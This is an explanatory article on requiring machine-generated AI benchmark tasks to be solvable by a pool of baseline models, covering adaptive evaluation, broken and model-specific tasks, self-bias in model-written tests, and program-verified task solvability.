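# Requiring automatically generated test tasks to be solvable by a pool of baseline models

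## What the solvability requirement is and where it came from

A solvability requirement is a rule for deciding which machine-written tasks count in a test of AI models. A task counts only if enough models in a fixed reference group can solve it. The rule exists to exclude flawed tasks, which are the easiest way to make a model fail.

Most tests of AI models are fixed lists of questions with known answers, and they become less useful over time. A test can no longer distinguish strong models once they all score near the top. Henniger and Poesia (2026) note in *The Token Games* that the best models came close to 90% on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, within about a year of its release. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *EvoProbe* that questions which stay public for long may turn up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Replacing the questions is expensive.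 In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) put the cost of some expert-written questions at hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

In an *adaptive evaluation*, the tasks change in response to how the tested models perform. A *generator*, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, writes tasks for the model under test, called the *target*. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. Its generator is a language model that proposes topics within a broad domain such as history, retrieves Wikipedia articles on each topic, and uses them to write questions and answers. The target, a second model, answers the questions without the articles. The generator is then prompted with the target's accuracy on each topic and told to find topics on which accuracy will be low, and the cycle repeats.

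Other generators work from different feedback. Guo and colleagues gave their generator a summary of where earlier attempts at computer-security tasks had failed, and all eight tested models scored lower on the next batch. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) had a model adjust numerical settings, such as grid size and number of moves, until the target model's accuracy came close to a chosen level. In some designs the generator, called an *author*, also competes in the test. Henniger and Poesia had 18 models compete in duels, taking turns setting each other puzzles. An author scored when it supplied a working solution to its puzzle and its opponent failed to find one.

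### Why a reward for failure attracts bad tasks

Li and colleagues define the difficulty of a question set as one minus the best model's accuracy on it. If every answer in the key were wrong, the best model would score zero and the set would have the maximum difficulty of 1. Their full objective also rewards differences between models' scores, which such a set would lack, but the search for new topics uses only accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may invent false answers, and they supply the Wikipedia articles (and, for mathematics, Python libraries) partly to prevent this.

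Mistakes of this kind are common. *FinEvo* (2026) describes a system that builds spreadsheet tasks from financial models. Only 27 of its 110 lines of tasks at first yielded a valid task. In the duels, 28.2% of all proposed puzzles came with a solution that did not work. The rate ranged from 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder. Strong models made mistakes too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, correctly recalled the theory behind an equation that Fermat posed as a challenge in 1657, but lost the round because of a multiplication error.

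A *broken task* has a wrong answer key, missing information or a faulty grader. A *model-specific task* has none of these faults, but its outcome depends on a peculiarity of one model or model family. Task authors have a motive to write model-specific tasks. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) told contestants that they would earn points for valid questions and for correct answers, and intended the best strategy to be asking questions that the contestant could answer and its rivals could not. Such a question may reveal a real difference in ability, or it may only test a quirk of the model that wrote it.

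### The procedure

The safeguard puts other models between the generator and the target.

1. The generator proposes a task, together with an answer key or a program that checks answers.
2. Each model in the *baseline pool*, a fixed set of reference models, attempts the task several times, without access to the generator's notes.
3. A grader marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. The *solvability filter* compares the results with limits that the evaluators chose beforehand, and admits or rejects the task.
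5. The target attempts the admitted tasks, and only these count.

A model's *pass rate* on a task is the share of its attempts that succeed. Repeated attempts are needed because a model's results can vary between runs. Guo and colleagues ran each of eight models three times on 48 tasks. On average, a model succeeded at least once on 52% of the tasks but all three times on only 30%, so in roughly a fifth of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The order of the options in multiple-choice questions adds further noise, so Gould and colleagues reshuffled the options and asked again until the estimated pass rate stabilized.

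The grader also needs to be tested. The procedure in *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) gives each new grader a correct answer, a wrong answer and a malformed one, and requires it to accept the first, reject the second and report a format error for the third. In one duel, a Claude Opus model found exactly the intended solution but lost the round because it wrapped the answer in the punctuation that marks computer code.

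To decide whether to admit a task, the evaluators must combine the pool's pass rates into a single measure of pool success. A simple measure is the number of pool models whose pass rate reaches some minimum. The *solvability floor* is the lowest pool success at which the filter admits a task. Many versions also have a *difficulty ceiling*, the highest pool success at which the filter admits a task. Tasks above the ceiling are too easy to tell models apart.

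### Three toy tasks

In a hypothetical pool of five models, A to E, ordered from strongest to weakest, each model attempts a task eight times. A model counts as a solver if it succeeds at least twice, a pass rate of at least 0.25. The task must have at least two solvers and at most four.

The first task is hard but sound. It asks for positive whole numbers *u* and *v* such that *u*² − 61*v*² = 1. The smallest such pair is *u* = 1,766,319,049 and *v* = 226,153,980, so guessing is hopeless, but a classical method finds it and a short program can check the answer.

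The second task is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. The answer is 9, because 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, so 7⁹⁶ does too, and the remaining factor, 7⁴ = 2,401, leaves 9. But the author made a mistake, and the answer key gives 3.

For the third, the author makes up a string of thirty random letters and runs it through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint. Nobody knows how to reverse the function. The task is to find a string with that fingerprint. The author has the string in its notes, but anyone else would have to search through more possibilities than any computer could try.

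The successes out of eight, again invented, might look like this:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | Solvers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation with *u* and *v* | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Admit |
| Remainder, wrong key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Reject |
| Fingerprint of a secret string | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

The second task is easy, and the four strongest models get it right every time, but the grader marks them wrong because the task author made an arithmetic error in the answer key. Model E has one success because it once made an error that gave the same wrong answer. Such accidents are a reason to require repeated success by more than one model. With the key corrected to 9, all five models solve the task, and the ceiling removes it as too easy.

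The third task is more instructive because it comes with a valid solution. Under the rules of the duels, its author would win the round. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, asks for a solution or a convincing argument that one exists, which the author could supply. It also asks that someone who knows exactly what to do could finish within the task's limits, but nobody could do that without the author's notes. The pool's attempts show this problem, which a check of the author's solution would miss.

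With the filter in place, a generator rewarded for the target's failures no longer gains from the second and third tasks. It now gains from tasks that part of the pool solves and the target does not, which is a much better incentive, though not a perfect one. The filter also doesn't identify why the pool failed a task. It would reject a sound problem that no model in the pool can solve, just as it rejects the secret string, because both produce a row of zeros.

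Admission also doesn't show that a task tests what its author meant it to test. In another duel, DeepSeek V3.2 set an encryption puzzle that was meant to require an argument about remainders, but its opponent found that the number 1 met all the conditions. A pool could easily solve such a task, and a ceiling on the pool's success would reject it only if every pool model found the shortcut.

### Ability and difficulty

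A pool result mixes two things, how able the models are and how hard the task is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on the evaluation of AI, treats them as separate variables behind a benchmark score. The simplest formula that connects them is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It puts ability and difficulty on one scale, and gives

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

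When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. A model of ability 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, on a task of difficulty 2. That is roughly two successes in eight attempts, which would just about meet the minimum in the toy example.

The Rasch formula helps explain what is wrong with the rejected tasks. It gives a more able model a better chance of success on every task. The secret string violates this, since a weak author solves it every time and the strongest outsider never does. The task with the wrong key also violates it, since only the weakest model in the pool succeeded. It would be wrong to call either task very difficult, because more ability would not help. Requiring a minimum success rate for the pool is a crude way to demand evidence that ability does help. One weakness of the formula is that it gives each model a single level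 of ability, although real models are often much better at some things than at others.

### Origins

Early filters selected only for model failure. Li and colleagues cite datasets from 2017 to 2020 whose builders, mostly with the help of human annotators, searched for questions that models got wrong. Much recent work still uses models only to exclude tasks that are too easy. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematical questions, accepted a submission only if at most three of five models answered it correctly, so questions that no model answered correctly could be included. Guo and colleagues dropped any task on which one designated model earned full marks.

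Other work used different ways to ensure that tasks could be solved. Guo and colleagues ran a reference solution through the grader and had human reviewers, with AI assistance, judge whether each task was solvable. Henniger and Poesia relied on the author's own solution. *FinEvo* makes a task harder when a solver succeeds and reviews whether the task is valid when a solver fails. Researchers who generate training environments for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, had faced the problem earlier. Some rewarded the generator for tasks that one solver could complete and another could not.

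Work on training data has used both a minimum and a maximum success rate to select tasks. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a generated task only if a model solves it between one and four times in six attempts, on the grounds that a task the model always solves teaches it nothing and a task it never solves gives no hint of what to fix. Only the model that the data is meant to improve attempts the tasks, so there is no pool of baseline models, and only the generator is being evaluated.

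The full rule, that a fixed pool of models must solve a task before it can count against the target, thus combines parts from several lines of work. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole rule. The closest is a check that Henniger and Poesia ran after their duels. They gave the valid puzzles to three fixed models, one of which had also been a contestant, and these solved between 57% and 81% of them. The contestants whose puzzles had most often defeated their opponents also most often defeated the three models, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that a few fixed models can be used to measure how hard a machine-written puzzle is. But the check did not affect which puzzles counted, so no contestant had a reason to write puzzles with the three models in mind.

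## How generated tasks come to exploit one model's peculiarities

When the pool solves a task and the target model fails it, the target may be weak at the skill being tested, or it may have failed because of a quirk that has little to do with that skill. A generator rewarded for the target's failures is rewarded in both cases. A model that both writes tasks and competes on them can also gain by writing tasks that suit its own habits. Requiring the pool to solve each task works fairly well against tasks that only their author can solve, but poorly against tasks that only the target fails.

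### A fault in the target and a habit of the author

A program called a tokenizer splits a language model's input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies differ between model families. Suppose a target's tokenizer splits a rare surname into pieces that the model confuses with a number. A generator that happens to find this fault can put the surname into an easy arithmetic problem, which the target gets wrong but models with other tokenizers get right. The task is complete and its answer key is correct, but the failure is poor evidence about the target's arithmetic.

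Researchers have deliberately built tasks that exploit one model's peculiarities. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024) describes a dataset built by exporting a model's vocabulary, looking for "trap words" likely to make the tokenizer fail, and writing questions around them. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of models with different tokenizers, one small change of wording caused 6 of 14 models to fail. A pool drawn from the other eight would have been able to solve the reworded task.

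A model's peculiar errors may not come from its tokenizer, though. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports a test in which models counted the items in a list. Every model did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings took up about four times as many tokens, which suggests that the number of tokens was not the problem. The models' mistakes were still distinctive. A single answer was a weak clue to which of seven models had given it, but a batch of wrong answers identified the model 93% of the time and its family almost always. A generator that gets the target's wrong answers as feedback therefore gets information about that family's typical errors, whatever their cause.

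A habit of the author model can be just as narrow. Suppose the author asks how many whole numbers lie between 3 and 17, and its key gives 15 because models in its family count both end points. Most other models exclude the end points and answer 13. A newer model from the same developer, trained on much of the same data, answers 15 and is marked correct. The task is arguably broken because its wording doesn't specify whether to count the end points, but neither the author nor other models in its family would find anything wrong if they checked it.

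### What happens when one model's successes decide the test

The most thorough evidence on tests aimed at one model predates today's chatbots. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing English datasets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, the *adversary*. Two, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used eighteen models in turn as the adversary, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters.

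The filtering method was a modified version of an algorithm called AFLite. It works as follows.

1. Train the adversary briefly on part of the dataset's training questions. Use it to turn every question, in both the training set and the test set, into a list of numbers that represents the question.
2. Fit a simple classifier on a random subset of the training questions, so that it predicts the answer from these numbers. Do this 64 times with different subsets.
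3. For each test question, compute the share of the classifiers that predict the correct answer.
4. Remove every test question for which the share is at least 0.75. Also remove the most predictable training questions, up to a fixed number per round.
5. Repeat with what remains until a round removes fewer training questions than that number. The surviving test questions form the new, harder test.

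Earlier researchers had run AFLite on a whole dataset before dividing it into training and test questions. Phang and colleagues instead trained the classifiers without the test questions, so that the classifiers could not learn from the questions they were filtering. They then gave each filtered test to all 18 models, which they had trained separately.

Filtering made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense datasets, perhaps because these were already harder for the models.

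The rankings became unreliable because they depended on which adversary had done the filtering, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Part of this variation is noise, because a few questions can move a model several places when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But the rankings also varied on the common-sense datasets, where most scores stayed well above chance. Stronger models still tended to do better on those datasets.

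Models did worst on tests filtered with their own base model, the pretrained network before its final training. Nearly all of them fell several places from their rank on the full test, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise alone would cause some drops among the top models, which have little room to rise, but it would also have raised some of the models in the middle.

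Suppose two equally able models, P and Q, each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of those failures are common to both. If an evaluator keeps only the 200 questions that P failed, P scores 0% on the resulting test and Q scores 50%. Selection alone creates this gap, which widens as the models' errors overlap less.

Filtering also favoured questions on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI. By the study's measure, they agreed 88.5% of the time on the full MNLI test set, but only 73.2% on the questions that survived filtering with the strongest adversary. Agreement fell by a similar amount on SNLI. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A search for one model's failures therefore collects both broken tasks and tasks that exploit that model's quirks, and a filter that removes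 the broken tasks will leave many of the others.

Questions that people wrote to fool a model gave similar results. For the dataset ANLI, annotators wrote examples for a model to answer and kept trying until it failed. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. When Phang and colleagues tested their own trained models on these rounds, most scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. This evidence is more limited because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries in the human-written datasets.

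In an adaptive evaluation, the target model is in the adversary's position. The effect could well be stronger than with AFLite, because a generator that finds one word that makes the target fail can write a hundred tasks around it, while AFLite could only choose among existing questions.

Phang and colleagues recommend comparing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure the test's difficulty. They also suggest filtering with several adversaries, which would lower scores more evenly across models but would still favour contentious questions.

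### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

Two studies from 2025 measured the opposite effect, in which a model does too well on a test it wrote itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language direction, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated all the texts, and either the model that wrote the text or an independent scoring program graded the translations. For each text, the researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best.

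They defined a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. GPT-4.1 had an average rank of 1.22 when it wrote and graded the test itself and about 1.52 when a rival did, a bias of −0.29. The bias was −0.26 for Gemini and −0.55 for Claude. Each model came first on its own benchmark. When the independent program did the grading, only the choice of texts could favour the model that wrote the test, and the bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. This smaller bias is the relevant one for a solvability filter, which acts on tasks and does not change the grading.

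Bias in grading, the larger part, may not be general. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no clear preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models choosing between texts showed no detectable preference for their own writing. This bias doesn't arise when a program checks the answers.

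A text can favour the model that wrote it even when that model isn't grading. Xu and colleagues found that models asked for a text together with its translation wrote texts that were easier to translate. Dropping the request for a translation did not remove the bias. Each model's texts also resembled one another more than the other models' texts, even across different topics. The bias was much weaker in English, where all three models write varied prose.

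The most striking peculiarity was the repetition of words, which garbled about 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba. One text about mobile phones ended with a single Aymara word repeated many times, which Gemini then translated as a clean sentence about "various other activities". Xu and colleagues treat this as a direct cause of self-bias, but the numbers are small. Their percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 garbled texts, GPT-4.1 from 8 and Claude from 5.

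As a remedy, the researchers kept only the 50 most varied texts out of each 200. With the independent grader, Gemini's bias was −0.24 on the 50 most repetitive texts and −0.17 on the 50 most varied, while Claude's went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. When the models also did the grading, the remedy helped less, and for GPT-4.1 it made no significant difference. The study also lacks a neutral standard, because it measures each model against the verdicts of two other models that may themselves be biased.

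*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models generate tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and compared the results with those on established human-written tests. To make hard and easy tests comparable, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus its ratio on the human-written test. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge. With the average mathematics bias, a model that matched the reference average on the human-written test would score about 10% above it on its own test. The figures for single models are less reliable than these averages because some models showed signs of having trained on the human-written questions. Such training raises those models' ratios on the human-written tests and lowers the other models'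 ratios, which makes self-bias look too small for the models that trained on the questions and too large for the rest.

The researchers then measured three possible sources separately. To isolate style, they had each model reword the human-written questions. To isolate subject matter, they had a stronger model reword and relabel the questions each generator wrote. To isolate errors in the answer key, they had each model write a new key for the human-written questions.

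| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Errors in the author's key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three figures add up to more than the total in both columns, so the sources must overlap, but errors in the answer key clearly matter most. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the grader marks the repeated mistake as correct.

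The remainder problem from the toy tasks, whose correct answer is 9, illustrates this. Suppose the author answers 3 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2, while a rival answers 9 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. If the author's first answer becomes the key, the author's second answer matches it with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rival's answer matches with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the author scores higher despite being the weaker model.

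Yuan and colleagues prove a general version. Let *pᵢ(y)* be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, and let there be *T* models. The average chance of matching one's own key, minus the average chance of matching a key from a randomly chosen model in the group, is

(1 / 2*T*²) × the sum of (*pᵢ(y)* − *pⱼ(y)*)² over all pairs of models *i*, *j* and all answers *y*.

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so models benefit on average from writing their own answer keys, and they benefit more when their answers differ more from each other. An individual model can still be an exception.

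In the main experiments, the mathematics bias started at 0.12. Sharing topics between generators, having them reword one another's questions, and correcting the answer keys using the other models' answers reduced it only to 0.10. Combining questions from several generators in equal parts reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose tests agreed with the combined test reduced it to 0.014. Most of the benefit therefore came from diluting each model's influence, since no model wrote more than part of the final test. Correcting the keys raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

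A more recent study found little self-bias overall. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested 24 models on 750 tasks that involve operating real software tools. An AI agent first completed each goal, and the system built the task from a record of that run. The 17 models whose families had also written tasks scored, on average, only 0.5 percentage points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest. But the difference varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, and GPT-5.4 mini had an advantage of 28.2 points, while two models did almost 20 points worse on their family's tasks. These gaps are hard to interpret, because one family may have written easier tasks than another. Kamiński and colleagues also ranked the models without their own-family tasks, which is more informative. GLM-5.1 dropped from second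 place to third, and the ranking otherwise hardly changed.

### Which cases the filter catches

The table below lists the possible combinations of author and pool results for a filter with a solvability floor. "Solves" in the pool column means enough pool models succeed to reach the floor. The author's result comes from a new attempt without its notes. The explanations are derived from the definitions, not from an experiment.

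| Author | Pool | Target | Likely explanation | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | Fails | Fails | Private habit, repeated error in the key, or rare skill of the author | Rejects |
| Solves | Only the author's relatives solve | Fails | Habit or error common to the author's family | Admits if the relatives reach the floor |
| Solves | Solves | Fails | Quirk of the target, or a real gap in its ability | Admits |
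| Solves | Solves | Solves | Ordinary task | Admits unless too easy |
| Solves | Fails | Solves | Author and target are related, or both are stronger than the pool | Rejects |
| Fails | Solves | Fails | Weakness common to author and target | Admits |
| Fails | Solves | Solves | Weakness of the author | Admits |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Broken task, or one too hard for every model | Rejects |
| Fails | Fails | Solves | Target is stronger than the rest, or made the same error as the key | Rejects |

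The first row shows the filter's main success. The filter removes tasks that only their author can solve, so models gain much less from the kind of self-favouring questions that the contest by Gould and colleagues encouraged. If Yuan and colleagues are right that errors in the answer key cause most self-bias, a filter should remove much of it, because models that don't make the author's mistake will fail the task. But the filter would also reject a sound task that depends on a rare skill of the author.

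The second row shows how the protection can fail. A pool with two models from the author's family may admit the question about the numbers between 3 and 17, since both of those models answer 15. Models similar to those in the pool have the same kind of advantage even if they write no tasks. *CoEval* (2026) describes a rule that no model may grade a model from its own vendor. Evaluators could likewise ignore results from models in the author's family when they count solvers.

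The filter is weakest on the third row because it ignores the target's result, so it treats a task that exposes a quirk of the target like any other solvable task. The easier the surname problem is for the other models, the more safely it clears the floor. A difficulty ceiling helps a little. In the toy pool of five, the ceiling allowed at most four solvers, so it would reject a surname problem that all five models solve. The generator can get around this by making the arithmetic harder until the weakest pool model fails. The task then has four solvers and passes, and the target still fails because of the surname.

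### Whether a failure unique to the target should count

One could argue that this is not a defect. If every other model can handle the surname, the target should too, and an evaluation that finds the fault has succeeded. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022), an account of a team's attempts to fool a question-answering model, defends a version of this view. The team accepted that its successful questions were less likely to occur in ordinary language, but considered them a fair target for improvement because people also use language to express subtle and unusual meanings, which a good model should be able to follow.

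The reply is right about finding weaknesses. A customer with that surname would receive wrong bills, and the baseline models' success shows that the task is reasonable. Failing on a rare word can also matter more than its frequency in ordinary text suggests, because someone who wants a model to fail can put the word into every message.

A target model that fails tasks the pool solves is not necessarily less able than the pool, because the generator searched only for the target's faults. If pool model A had been the target, the generator might have found a word that only A misreads, and the original target would have solved that task. A fair comparison would give the generator the same number of attempts against each model and count the distinct faults it found in each.

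Finding weaknesses and estimating general ability therefore require different samples of tasks. To find weaknesses, the generator should concentrate on whatever kinds of task the target fails. The results should be listed by distinct fault, so that a hundred tasks built on one surname count as a single entry. A simple control can confirm each entry. In the surname example, the evaluator substitutes a common surname, changes nothing else, and checks whether the target now succeeds.

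To estimate ability, the evaluators need tasks chosen without regard to the target's answers, in proportions that match the intended use. If the test has too many tasks of one kind, they can correct the proportions with weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 admitted tasks contain the surname. The target fails all 40 and solves 51 of the other 60 (85%), for a raw score of 51%. A pool model that solves 85% of each kind appears 34 points better.

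If only 1% of tasks in ordinary use contain such a name, each surname task should have a weight of 0.01/0.40 = 0.025 and each other task 0.99/0.60 = 1.65. The target's weighted score is then 0.99 × 85%, or about 84%, and the gap shrinks to less than one point.

Weighting requires an estimate of how common each kind of task is, which may be little more than a guess. It also works only if the tasks within each kind are a fair sample. If the generator wrote the other 60 tasks in response to the target's failures as well, 85% is too low, and no weight for the surname will correct it. It is safer to use the adaptive search only to identify kinds of task that cause trouble, and then to write a new batch of each kind without feedback from the target. The failure rate on the new batch shows how serious the weakness is, and the frequency of that kind of task determines how much it should affect the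 overall score.

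## Who must solve the task: its author, a program, people or other models

The solvability filter uses other models to show that a task can be solved, but evaluators can instead make the author solve its own task, run a program that finds the answer, or recruit people. What a success proves depends on what the solver knows and how much it has in common with the author.

### The author solves its own task

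As the secret string showed, checking the solution that an author supplies isn't enough. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025), a collection of seven games between language models, therefore makes authors solve their own tasks without their notes. One of the games, MathQuiz, has a two-step check.

1. A program draws a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and tells the author to write a mathematics question with that number as its answer.
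2. The program removes the number from the text that the author can see and asks the author to answer its own question. The opponent receives the question only if the author arrives at the same number.

In one game the hidden number was 439. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that is one more than a multiple of 6 and five more than a multiple of 7. The numbers that meet both conditions are 42 apart (19, 61, 103 and so on), and the first one above 400 is 439, which is prime. Claude found the number, but its opponent, Llama 3.1 405B, did not.

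The check shows that the author can work out the answer from the wording of the question. An author that asked for the secret string would fail, because it could no longer look the string up. Khan and colleagues put the odds of a lucky guess at 1 in 1,000, but the odds are better when the question limits the possible answers. For example, there are only 90 primes between 400 and 1,000.

The check is much weaker against errors that the author makes consistently. Suppose the hidden number is 3 and the author asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, which is 9. In the earlier illustration, the author answered 3 with probability 0.8, so it would pass the check four times out of five. If the hidden number were 15, an author that always counts both end points would write the question about the whole numbers between 3 and 17, answer 15 and pass every time.

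Self-solving takes very little extra compute, since it adds only one or a few attempts by a model that is already taking part. Its main drawback is that it can exclude sound tasks, because some problems are easy to construct and hard to solve. An author can multiply two large primes instantly but may be unable to recover them from the product once it has forgotten them. In another of the games, PyJail, the author builds a restricted Python environment and must escape from it before its opponent tries. Authors managed this less than 2% of the time, and some of the environments they failed to escape from may have been sound challenges that a stronger model could have solved.

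The questions that passed were rarely difficult. Opponents answered incorrectly in fewer than 10% of MathQuiz games. The thirteen models that Khan and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer models may well do better as authors.

### SKATE: keeping only the questions that authors could answer

SKATE, a contest by Gould and colleagues, shows how a self-solving rule changes the mix of questions. It ran for 50 rounds with six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. In each round, every model had to write a short Python program, and all six, including the program's author, predicted what it would print. The researchers ran the program to get the correct answer, so no author could put a mistake in the answer key. Each author also had to supply nine different wrong answers and avoid questions too similar to its own earlier ones,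 with three tries per round to meet these conditions.

The questions were multiple-choice. The system kept repeating each one, every time with the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones in random order, until the standard error of the pass rate *p* over *N* attempts

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

had fallen below 0.05. A model that is right half the time needs about 100 attempts to reach this precision, and one that is right nine times out of ten needs about 36. If the first batch of answers is all right or all wrong, the formula gives zero and the attempts stop at once. Pass rates of exactly 0 or 1 are thus less certain than they look.

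The prompt told authors to write the hardest question whose output they could predict at least 55% of the time. Each question had four options, so a model that knew the answer in 40% of its attempts and guessed at random in the rest would reach 55%. The game did not enforce this condition. Three of the models began with questions that were too easy for them, and the other three with questions they could not answer. Most then moved towards the intended difficulty as they saw their own results.

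Gould and colleagues applied the 55% condition afterwards, as a filter in their analysis. They grouped the questions by author and calculated how far each model's average pass rate was above or below that of its competitors. Self-favouring became clearer once they dropped the questions on which the author had scored 55% or less. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4 then had their greatest advantage on their own questions, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. Haiku 3.5 was excluded as an author because it had not scored above 55% on any question it wrote.

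Gould and colleagues read this as evidence that models can write questions that favour themselves. But some of the pattern would appear even if no model did so, because keeping the questions that one model solves raises its score relative to equally able rivals. This is the reverse of the effect in Phang and colleagues' tests.

The question authors also seem to have made little strategic use of what they knew. In trial games with four models, Gould and colleagues varied how much information the authors received, from nothing to every earlier question with every model's pass rate, and the final rankings hardly changed.

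An author's advantage on its own tasks matters more to a test's fairness than the cause of that advantage. A rule that keeps every task the author solves will never remove the tasks that only the author can solve. Those tasks become a larger share of the test as the rule removes the ones the author fails. If an author fails 60 of its 100 questions and is the only model to solve 10 of the remaining 40, the share of questions that only the author can solve rises from 10% to 25%.

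Gould and colleagues don't regard self-solving as strictly necessary, because a question on which all models do equally well has no effect on the ranking, so impossible questions only waste effort. This is reasonable for a contest that compares models in pairs on the same questions. It doesn't apply to a test that reports the share of tasks a target solves, because every impossible task lowers that share. It also doesn't apply when the generator is rewarded for the target's failure.

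### A program finds or checks the solution

SKATE got its answers by running the code, so models could pose questions they could not answer themselves. The questions from a game between GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Haiku models also separated Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4, two stronger models that had written none of them. Requiring models to solve their own questions would have ruled out many of the harder ones.

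A program can also prove that a much larger task has a solution. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) built 300 tasks in which an AI agent buys supplies and plans production with the business software Odoo. A typical task is to deliver several customers' orders on time at the lowest cost, given the warehouse's stock and each supplier's prices and delivery times.

The tasks come from a single formal specification. An expert describes the work, and an engineer turns the description into variables, constraints and a goal, such as minimizing spending. The generator fills in random prices, quantities and deadlines. It keeps the task if a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying every constraint, finds a solution and proves that no better one exists. The instructions, starting database, reference solution and grader all derive from the same specification, so they are less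 likely to contradict one another than if someone had written each separately.

The generator rejected 732 sets of parameters while producing 300 tasks, so about 29% passed. Quick preliminary checks removed 275 of them. The solver ran out of time on the other 457, even after a second try with a 15-second limit. Rana and Ivanov describe all 732 as infeasible, but some of the 457 may have had solutions that the solver needed more time to find. The rejections were spread almost evenly across the intended difficulty levels, with 253 easy, 243 medium and 236 hard.

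The evidence for the tasks that passed is strong. Rana and Ivanov entered each reference solution into the software, and the grader gave it full marks on all 300 tasks, while an agent that did nothing always scored zero. In 16,159 trials, no agent met all the constraints and also beat the supposed optimum, a result that would have exposed an error in the specification or the grader. The proof that the tasks are solvable doesn't depend on how capable the tested models are. Agents met every constraint in only 25.9% of trials and reached the optimum in 17.4%, but the evaluators know that contradictory constraints did not cause the failures.

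The proof applies only to the specification, though. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that a specification may omit a business rule or state it wrongly, in which case the solver, the reference solution and the grader will all share the mistake. The solver also receives the constraints directly, whereas the agent has to gather them from the instructions and the software's records, including notes attached to customers, suppliers and products. If the instructions express a rule unclearly, the task still has a solution, but an agent may be unable to tell what the solution must satisfy.

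A reference solution has a similar weakness when an AI model writes it. Guo and colleagues ran a reference solution through the grader for each of their security tasks, but they warn that a passing score isn't enough to show that a solver could succeed with only the access it has during the test. For example, the solution might be a script containing a password that the author knows but that appears nowhere in the system under attack. The script would earn full marks even though no other solver could find the password.

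Guo and colleagues looked for this fault in the records of failed trial runs. AI reviewers compared the solver's actions with the code of the service it was attacking, and asked whether the solver could have obtained the information it needed by interacting with the service. They attributed the failure to the task if a service error or an inaccessible clue had blocked progress, and otherwise to the solver. The researchers repaired small defects and excluded tasks with serious unresolved ones. They kept 66 of 169 candidates, but not all the others were faulty, because they kept only one task per author and category in each round even when several were sound.

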